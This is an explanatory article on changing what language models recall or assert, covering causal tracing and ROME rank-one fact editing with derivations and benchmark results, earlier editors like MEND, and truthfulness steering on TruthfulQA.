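# Changing what a language model recalls or asserts: ROME-style fact editing and truthfulness steering

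## Recalling a fact, asserting a claim, and changing either from inside the model

Large language models are neural networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They absorb many facts about the world from the large amounts of writing they are trained on, but a model consists of billions of numbers and has no table of facts that someone could open and correct. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for ways to change a model's factual output by changing those numbers directly, which takes far less computation than training the model again.

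Researchers have developed fact editing and truthfulness steering in parallel. Fact editing rewrites a small part of the model's stored parameters so that it gives a different answer about one subject. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced its best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Truthfulness steering leaves the parameters unchanged and shifts the model's intermediate results as it generates text, to make its answers true more often. The main example is ITI, which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested in *Inference-Time Intervention* on questions that invite popular misconceptions.

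Papers on fact editing usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, so that the model places the Space Needle in, say, Paris.

### One prompt through the model

Suppose the model receives the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", one of Meng and colleagues' own examples. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version). From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to the vector at each token position. This running total is the residual stream. In Meng and colleagues' notation, layer *l* updates the stream at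 position *i* like this:

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}$$

The attention heads contribute *a*, the MLP layer contributes *m*, and the last term is the total from the layer before.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at "downtown" can read from "Space" or "le" and write what it finds into the vector at "downtown"; it can never read ahead. Without attention, that last vector would hold no trace of which building the sentence is about. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, and also called a feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple function that mostly suppresses negative values, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

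$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

Here *x* is the normalised residual stream at that position. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at "downtown" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Seattle" should have the highest. The model then adds the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the process for the next one.

Meng and colleagues hypothesise that the middle MLP layers add the Space Needle's properties to the stream at "le", the last token of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant property, its location in Seattle, to "downtown".

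The matrices in these formulas are weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt until someone changes them. The vectors are activations, which the model computes on every run and then discards. People often confuse the two when they discuss ROME, partly because the ROME paper intervenes on both. ROME changes one weight matrix, $W_{proj}$ in a single layer, and every later conversation uses the altered matrix. Causal tracing, the experiment that Meng and colleagues used to decide where to edit, only overwrites activations during a run and leaves the weights unchanged. Steering also acts on activations. ITI adds a fixed vector to the output of selected attention heads at each token the model generates, and the original behaviour returns when the additions stop.

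### Two ways to be wrong

A model may give a false answer because its weights hold a wrong or outdated fact. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a 2019 model that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK. Johnson has since left office, so that correction would now be outdated too. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, started from a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. Researchers developed fact editing for cases like these, where someone has to supply the right answer.

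In other cases, the model has information about the right answer but outputs something else. Repeating a popular misconception is the standard example. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written to provoke "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely continuations given the model's training text. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The larger model is better at imitating what people write, including this superstition. In 2021, the best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Those scores are now out of date, but the questions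 became the standard test for steering.

Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. Truthfulness in this sense depends on what the model asserts, and it can rise without the model recalling more facts. For this reason they also score whether answers are informative.

Li and colleagues offered evidence that a model can represent the correct answer internally while repeating a misconception, which TruthfulQA alone cannot show. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to separate true answers from false ones. On LLaMA-7B, the probes' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the truthfulness rate of the model's own answers. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because a probe chooses between two labels and would get half right by guessing, whereas the model has to write an answer from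 scratch.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares how well a model's output probabilities and its internal activations identify correct answers. For each of about 1,700 questions, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They ranked the answers by output probability and again by a linear classifier on the activations, then counted how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Across three open models, the internal ranking did better by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on a separate set of questions, so it cannot simply have memorised these answers. These results are better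 evidence of hidden information than the 40-point gap, and they suggest that the amount depends heavily on the model.

In newer and larger models, a larger share of factual failures comes from not recalling an encoded fact, rather than from never having encoded it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text that precedes it in the original passage, and as known if the model can also answer ordinary questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. When they reasoned first, the failure rate fell to 11 or 12%.

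Part of that gap follows from the definitions. A fact counts as "encoded" if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as "known" only if it correctly answers all four questions, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. The definitions don't explain why the gap is so much larger for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, a small difference, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited.

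So when a recent model gets an encyclopedic fact from its training data wrong, it has more often failed to retrieve the fact than failed to store it. Outdated facts, however, remain the natural target for editing. Not every retrieval failure is a TruthfulQA failure, in which a model repeats a myth. For example, a model that cannot name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Calderon and colleagues' example) is not repeating a myth, so a method that makes models avoid myths may not help.

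### What counts as a successful change

Four criteria for judging edits recur in the literature under different names. Efficacy is whether an edit changes the answer to the prompt it was made for. After the edit, for example, "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" should yield Boris Johnson. Some papers require the new answer to be the model's top prediction. The main efficacy score on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled, only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% by that standard.

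Paraphrase generalisation, which Mitchell and colleagues call generality, means that the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded, for instance as "Who is the UK PM?" An edit can pass the efficacy test without generalising to paraphrases. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the first layer of a fact-checking model on one correction at a time, they changed every targeted prediction but only 42% of the predictions for paraphrases.

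Specificity, or locality, is whether an edit preserves the facts it should not affect. An edit about the prime minister should not alter which team Messi plays for, and it rarely does. Closely related facts are harder to preserve. Mitchell and colleagues edited a small model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, and found that it then named him as vice president as well. Meng and colleagues found that checking randomly chosen unrelated facts, as earlier work had done, was too insensitive to detect such errors, so they tested neighbouring subjects instead.

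Persistence is whether an effect lasts through further edits, further training or a long answer. To test an edit's persistence, someone might correct the model's answer about who is prime minister, correct a hundred other facts, and then ask about the prime minister again. A steered answer might reject the knuckle-cracking myth at first but repeat it three paragraphs later. None of the headline scores in the three editing papers above measures persistence.

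Steering papers adapt the same criteria. Li and colleagues measure efficacy by how many TruthfulQA answers are both true and informative. They check for side effects by measuring how far the intervention shifts the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

### Editing before ROME

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and until 2020 few researchers had asked what they were for. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an answer by rewriting the MLP formula as a sum:

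$$FF(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ is a row of the layer's first matrix and acts as a pattern detector. Its value $v_i$ is the corresponding row of the second matrix. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to the residual stream. To test this reading, researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

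These patterns are phrases and topics, however, rather than stored facts about named subjects. The memories also act in combination. A typical input activated hundreds of them per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT, a model that fills in blanks, for neurons tied to individual facts. They raised each MLP neuron's activation step by step from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They kept the neurons that mattered across many phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact. They had tuned their thresholds until the average fell between two and five, so this count is less informative than the neurons' causal effect. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct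 answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the vector for the old object from the neurons' value rows and added a multiple of the vector for the new one. The new answer ranked first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. This shows that the location mattered, but the success rate was too low for the method to be useful as an editor.

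De Cao and colleagues edited facts without first locating where the model stores them. Their KnowledgeEditor is a second neural network that predicts the weight change for a given correction by rescaling the gradient, the direction in which ordinary training would move each weight. It is trained to make the edited model give the new answer while keeping predictions on other inputs nearly constant. On question answering, 94.65% of its edits succeeded and 98.73% of other predictions were preserved. Fine-tuning all layers succeeded every time but preserved only 67.55% of other predictions.

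KnowledgeEditor broke down on larger models, and Mitchell and colleagues designed MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) to scale. The obstacle is size. A matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has a gradient of 100 million numbers, too many for a small network to take in. But at any one token position that gradient is the product of just two vectors, the input *u* to the layer and the error signal *δ* at its output. MEND therefore learns to turn these two vectors into two better ones, and updates the weights with their product:

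$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^{\top}$$

MEND's training rewards the right answer on a rewording of the edited prompt and penalises changed predictions on a random unrelated input. MEND reached 89% edit success on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, compared with 4% for KnowledgeEditor.

On a smaller model, MEND's success rate fell from 98% for a single edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that both trained editors are tied to the weights they learned on, so MEND gets worse as edits move the model away from those weights. *PropMEND* (2025), which extends the method, traces a major limitation to MEND's training losses, which reward correct answers to rewordings of a new fact but not to questions about its consequences.

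The trained editors were also poor at combining generalisation with specificity. When Meng and colleagues ran MEND on CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, it passed 99.1% of efficacy tests and 65.4% of paraphrase tests, but correct answers about neighbouring subjects fell from 78.1% to 37.9%. Training MEND on CounterFact itself raised the paraphrase score to 97.0% but reduced correct answers about neighbouring subjects to 5.5%. In one of their examples, a MEND edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine did the same to Robert Millikan, another physicist.

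## Causal tracing and the ROME method, 2022

KnowledgeEditor and MEND learned from examples how to change a model's weights, without identifying where the model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues first used causal tracing to investigate where facts are stored. They then built ROME, mainly to test what the tracing had suggested and secondarily to correct models.

### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown" again, with "Seattle" as the answer.

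In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the researchers save its activations at every token and layer.

The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer processes them. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so the model can still predict that a place name should follow. But it has lost much of the information about which building the sentence describes, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.

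The restored run adds the noise again but overwrites one activation with its saved clean value, for instance the residual stream at "le" after layer 15. The later layers then receive one clean vector among many corrupted ones. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information that helps produce the answer. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where this information is.

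Two differences summarise the runs. Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability when the researchers restore the state at token *i* and layer *l*. The total effect is the damage that the noise does:

$$TE = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

The indirect effect of a state is the part of the damage that restoring it repairs:

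$$IE = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 60% to 5%, and restoring one vector raises it to 35%. The total effect is then 55 percentage points, and that vector's indirect effect is 30 points. The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to find the parts of a language model behind its gender bias.

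A large indirect effect means that restoring a clean state is enough to bring the answer back in an otherwise damaged run. The state may still not be necessary, since other parts of the network might supply the same information without it.

### What the traces showed in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, running each with ten samples of noise. Without noise, the model gave the correct next token an average probability of 27.0%, and the noise reduced this to 8.47%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

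Restoring a single residual-stream vector had the largest average effects at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers, and at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. The effect at the prompt's last token is unsurprising, because the model reads its prediction from the last vector there, and restoring that vector restores the prediction completely. The effect at the subject's last token peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. Its exact size is uncertain, because an appendix gives the restored probability at that peak as 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. The best layer also differs between facts. When the researchers picked the most effective vector on the subject's last token separately for each fact, the probability rose to 19.5% on average.

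The new discovery was the effect at the subject's last token. A model like GPT-2 processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so its vector at "le" cannot depend on "is in downtown". If the clean vector at "le" is enough to bring back "Seattle", the model must have gathered information about the Space Needle's location before it processed the words that call for a location.

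To find out which components put the information there, the researchers restored the outputs of the MLP layers and the attention heads separately. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, while the attention effect was 1.6. Both figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once, because restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output had almost no effect. They are therefore not directly comparable with the 8.7 points for a single residual-stream vector, which already contains everything the earlier layers added. At the prompt's last token, attention had the larger effect. It peaked around layer 32, where restoring the attention output raised the correct answer's probability to 16.5%.

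A further experiment tested whether the restored vector works through later MLP layers. The researchers restored a clean vector at the subject's last token but froze all MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. So an early vector identifies the subject, but the middle MLP layers must still turn it into an answer, whereas a vector from a higher layer already contains what they add. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such change.

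Some facts don't follow the average pattern. For Windows Media Player, the decisive token was the first one, "Windows", which is enough to suggest Microsoft. Recalling that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo depended on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". In these cases the model may be using an association with part of the name. Recall usually, but not always, happens at the last token of the subject.

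The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), although attention in the first few layers was more prominent in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

### The hypothesis about storage

These results led Meng and colleagues to hypothesize that middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later copies the requested properties. In this account, each middle layer adds some of the properties, and the additions accumulate.

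"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also conjectures that no middle layer has a special role, so any fact could be stored equally well in any one of them. It bases this on earlier work, which found that swapping the order of a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. ROME relies on this conjecture because it edits only one layer, although the traces show an effect spread over many.

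### Later checks on the tracing

The size of the peak depends heavily on how researchers corrupt the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high as the swap did, and after a swap the peak around layer 16 was no longer obvious. They attribute the difference to noise producing inputs unlike the training data, which may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact. They found some evidence for this in a different task, where noise disrupted the behaviour of particular attention heads, but they did not conclude that the noise results are illusory.

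Restoring many layers together also inflates the peak. For windows of three, five and ten layers, Zhang and Nanda found that the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Whether the last subject token stands out depends on the measure. With noise, its total effect was 1.74 times that of the middle subject tokens when they measured probabilities, but only 0.77 times when they measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. The original experiment used noise, ten-layer windows and probabilities, each of which makes the site look sharper.

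Later studies have found the same site in many newer models, mostly with the same noise method. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original heatmaps on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the site in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Diffusion models fill in masked words in any order and can use the whole prompt at every position, so they don't have to compute a subject's properties before processing the rest of the sentence. LLaDA and Dream still showed the largest MLP effect at the subject's last token, though their peaks were weaker and more diffuse.

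Attention probably contributes more to factual recall in Alibaba's Qwen models than in GPT-2, but two studies disagree on whether it contributes more than the MLP layers do. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models and found the familiar MLP pattern in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, restoring early attention layers had an unusually large effect, and they concluded that these models recall facts more through early attention than through MLP layers. In their severing test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, however, severing the most important attention layer removed only 8% of the effect, compared with 84% for the most important MLP layer. They argue that attention can route information around a severed layer, and blocking attention outputs across five layers did substantially reduce fact-related predictions. Park and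 Jo also saw an early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B but judged it secondary to the MLP effect.

Later evidence counts against the conjecture that all middle layers are interchangeable. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that could produce a fact. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed Merkel's vector through a few selected layers and filled the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and removing any layer from such a set made recall fail. Most facts also had at least one alternative set that worked, usually with more layers and deeper in the network.

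These results agree with the original account that recall builds up over several layers and finishes fairly early in the model. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored in one place. Each layer in a set makes a different, necessary contribution, and the model has backups that restoring states in a noisy run would not reveal.

### A weight matrix as a memory

In this derivation, *W* stands for $W_{proj}$, the matrix that ROME changes. In GPT-2 XL it turns a vector of 6,400 numbers into one of 1,600. Meng and colleagues call the input a key *k* and the output a value *v*, and treat the matrix as a linear associative memory, a model of storage from the 1970s in which multiplying a key by a matrix retrieves its value. The key here is the whole pattern of activity across the neurons, whereas in Geva and colleagues' reading of MLP layers each neuron has its own key and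 value.

Suppose the matrix already stores many pairs. Put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix *K* and their values as the columns of *V*. A matrix cannot usually store all the pairs exactly, so assume that *W* is the best compromise, the one that minimises the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that such a matrix satisfies

$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

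Now add a new pair. The key $k_*$ represents the Space Needle and the value $v_*$ represents being in Paris. The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should store this pair exactly and keep the error on the old pairs as small as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, which a Lagrange multiplier handles. With a vector $\Lambda$ of multipliers, the function to minimise is

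$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix removes *V*, and what remains is $(\hat{W} - W)KK^{\top} = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Write *C* for $KK^{\top}$ and multiply by its inverse:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

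The condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the memory should return and the one it returns now. The added matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. It can change all of the roughly ten million entries of *W*, although the two vectors contain only 8,000 numbers in total. MEND's update for a single token has the same form, but ROME computes the two vectors from this formula instead of using a trained network to find them. Bau and colleagues had used the formula in 2020 to edit networks that generate images.

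GPT-2's matrix was not trained as a least-squares memory, and its stored pairs are unknown, but neither problem matters much to the derivation. *V* drops out, and the same formula results if the aim is to change the matrix's current outputs on the old keys as little as possible. The keys matter only through *C*, which records how strongly and in what combinations the neurons fire. The researchers estimated *C* from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. Multiplying *C* by a constant does not change the update, so the estimate needs to capture only the relative sizes of its entries.

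### A two-dimensional example

The formula is easier to follow with keys and values of two numbers each. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that it returns every key unchanged, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This *C* results if the memory holds the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. Because the first direction is used more, an edit should disturb it less.

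Before the edit, the matrix returns (1, 1) for $k_*$. The gap to the desired value is (0, 2) − (1, 1) = (−1, 1). Next, $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), and its product with $k_*$ is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Dividing the gap by 1.25 gives $\Lambda$ = (−0.8, 0.8). The edited matrix is therefore

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

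It sends $k_*$ to (0.8 − 0.8, 0.2 + 1.8) = (0, 2), exactly as intended.

The edit also changes what the old keys return. The key (1, 0) now returns (0.8, 0.2) instead of (1, 0), and the key (0, 1) returns (−0.8, 1.8) instead of (0, 1), a shift four times as large. The formula shifts the output for (0, 1) more because the memory holds that key only once, compared with four times for (1, 0). Weighted by those counts, the total squared error on the old keys is 4 × 0.08 + 1.28 = 1.6. An update that ignored *C* would have shifted both outputs equally, for a total of 2.5.

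In general, the edit changes the output for any other key *k* by a fraction of the original gap:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 0.2 for (1, 0) and 0.8 for (0, 1). For (4, −1) it is zero, so that key still returns (4, −1). In a language model, if a subject's key resembles the Space Needle's after weighting by $C^{-1}$, the edit will also pull that subject part of the way towards Paris. Tests of specificity therefore need to use closely related subjects. With 6,400 dimensions instead of two, there is much more room for most keys not to overlap.

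### Choosing the key and the value

ROME still needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ for the new fact. To get the key, Meng and colleagues run the subject's name through the model and record the input to $W_{proj}$ at the name's last token, in layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. This vector depends somewhat on the preceding text, so they average it over 20 short random prefixes that the model generates. Without the prefixes, the method's overall score on CounterFact fell slightly, from 89.2 to 86.1.

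No similar recording exists for the value, because the model has never produced a vector that means "the Space Needle, which is in Paris". The researchers find one by optimisation. They replace the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector *z*, check what the model predicts, and adjust *z* by gradient descent for up to 20 steps. The weights stay fixed during this search. The quantity to minimise is

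$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{KL}\!\left(P_{m:=z}[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[x \mid p']\right)$$

where $m:=z$ means that *z* stands in for the layer's output. The first term falls as the new object $o^*$, here "Paris", becomes more likely after the prompt *p*, averaged over the random prefixes $x_j$. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It compares the model's predictions with and without *z* on the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a". If *z* made the model continue with "city" or "restaurant" instead of "tower", this term would grow. The aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris without changing what kind of thing it is.

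The best *z* becomes $v_*$, and the formula writes the key-value pair into the matrix. The whole edit took about two seconds on one graphics card. MEND takes about a tenth of a second per edit but first needs hours or days of training.

### CounterFact and zsRE

The researchers first tested ROME on zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering benchmark that De Cao et al. and Mitchell et al. had used. A typical record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service, the answer 1958, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question. On 10,000 such records, ROME put the right answer first for 99.8% of the original questions and 88.1% of the rewordings. Plain fine-tuning reached 99.6% and 82.1%. A version of MEND trained on zsRE generalised better to the rewordings than ROME did, reaching 99.4% on the original questions and 99.3% on the rewordings.

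The zsRE specificity score, which is measured on randomly chosen questions, is a weak test for side effects. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered only 24.2% of these questions correctly, and the score after editing was between 23.2% and 24.9% for every method. Because zsRE asks for true answers, the model may already assign a fairly high probability to some of the "new" facts, which makes them easier to insert.

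Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to avoid both weaknesses. It has 21,919 records, each asking for a false fact that the model initially considers less likely than the true one. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit uses the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and the record supplies several kinds of test around it:

- Two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", test generalisation.
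- Ten neighbourhood prompts test specificity. They ask about other organisations that really are based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, and the answers should stay the same.
- Open-ended prompts ask the model to write about the subject without naming the fact, for instance about the restaurants around the university's headquarters.

In paraphrase tests, as in efficacy tests, the new object only has to be more probable than the old one. In a neighbourhood test, the old object has to remain more probable. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three pass rates, which is low if any of them is low. For the open-ended texts, one measure compares the model's vocabulary with that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property, and another detects repetitive writing.

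In 20,534 of the 20,877 CounterFact records that Park and Jo counted, the answer is a single token under LLaMA's tokenizer. A high score is therefore evidence that a method can change one word, not that it can insert a long name or a description.

### Results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

The comparison covered 7,500 CounterFact records on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J. Both fine-tuning baselines changed the same kind of matrix as ROME, in one layer. Plain fine-tuning trained that matrix on the new statement without restriction, while constrained fine-tuning limited how far each weight could move.

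| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL, unedited** | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| **GPT-J, unedited** | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
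| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Every method in the table changes the answer to the edited prompt, but they differ in how they affect other prompts. Plain fine-tuning generalises to paraphrases but also spreads the new answer to neighbouring subjects, and on GPT-J it got almost 90% of the neighbourhood prompts wrong. Constrained fine-tuning preserves answers about neighbouring subjects but fails on about half of the paraphrases. ROME was the only method in the 2022 comparison that did well on both. On GPT-2 XL, it passed 96.4% of the paraphrase tests and scored only 2.7 points below the unedited model on neighbouring subjects.

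These pass rates depend only on which of two objects is more probable, so the researchers also report the difference between the two probabilities. Across CounterFact, the unedited model gave the true object a probability 4.8 percentage points higher than the false one on average. After a ROME edit, the false object was more probable by 97.9 points on the edited prompt and by 62.7 on paraphrases. MEND's margin on paraphrases was 12.2 points, so ROME's advantage lies in the size of the margin as well as the pass rate. The 97.9-point margin is strange, though, because GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of only 27% on facts that it completed correctly in the tracing experiment. The model therefore gives an edited fact a far higher probability than one it learned in training.

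The generated texts show similar differences. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. It still gave Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, the same error the unedited model had made. After a separate edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, which the edit did not mention.

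Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and constrained fine-tuning for 50 false facts, making 150 judgements of consistency and 150 of fluency. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times as likely to rate the text from constrained fine-tuning as more fluent. The automatic measure of repetitiveness did not show this difference in fluency, with nearly equal scores of 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning. One of ROME's less fluent samples, about a man the edit had made a baseball player, contained the phrase "The outfielder was the outfielder who". The study was small and compared ROME with only one other method, but its result on consistency agrees with the larger automatic tests.

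### Editing in other places

If the tracing identifies where the model recalls facts, edits should work best there. To test this, the researchers applied ROME at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL. Edits at the subject's last token in the middle layers did best on both generalisation and specificity, with generalisation peaking at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens did clearly worse on at least one of these measures.

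Meng and colleagues also tried changing attention weights in layer 33, near the peak of the attention effect at the end of the prompt. Both this edit and ROME made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with Rome. When asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the attention-edited model called it a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the ROME-edited model continued with St. Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing a fact and saying it. In their account, the attention edit taught the model a sentence, while ROME changed something the model used across contexts. The comparison is not quite even, because they edited the attention weights by constrained fine-tuning, which also generalised poorly when applied to MLP weights.

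They took these results as support for their account of storage. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that the size of the tracing effect only very weakly predicts whether an edit succeeds.

### Limits that the researchers stated

All of the editing results come from models with at most 6 billion parameters that had not been further trained as chat assistants. ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues did not present it as a practical way to maintain a model. They left larger batches to a successor, MEMIT, which spreads thousands of edits over several layers.

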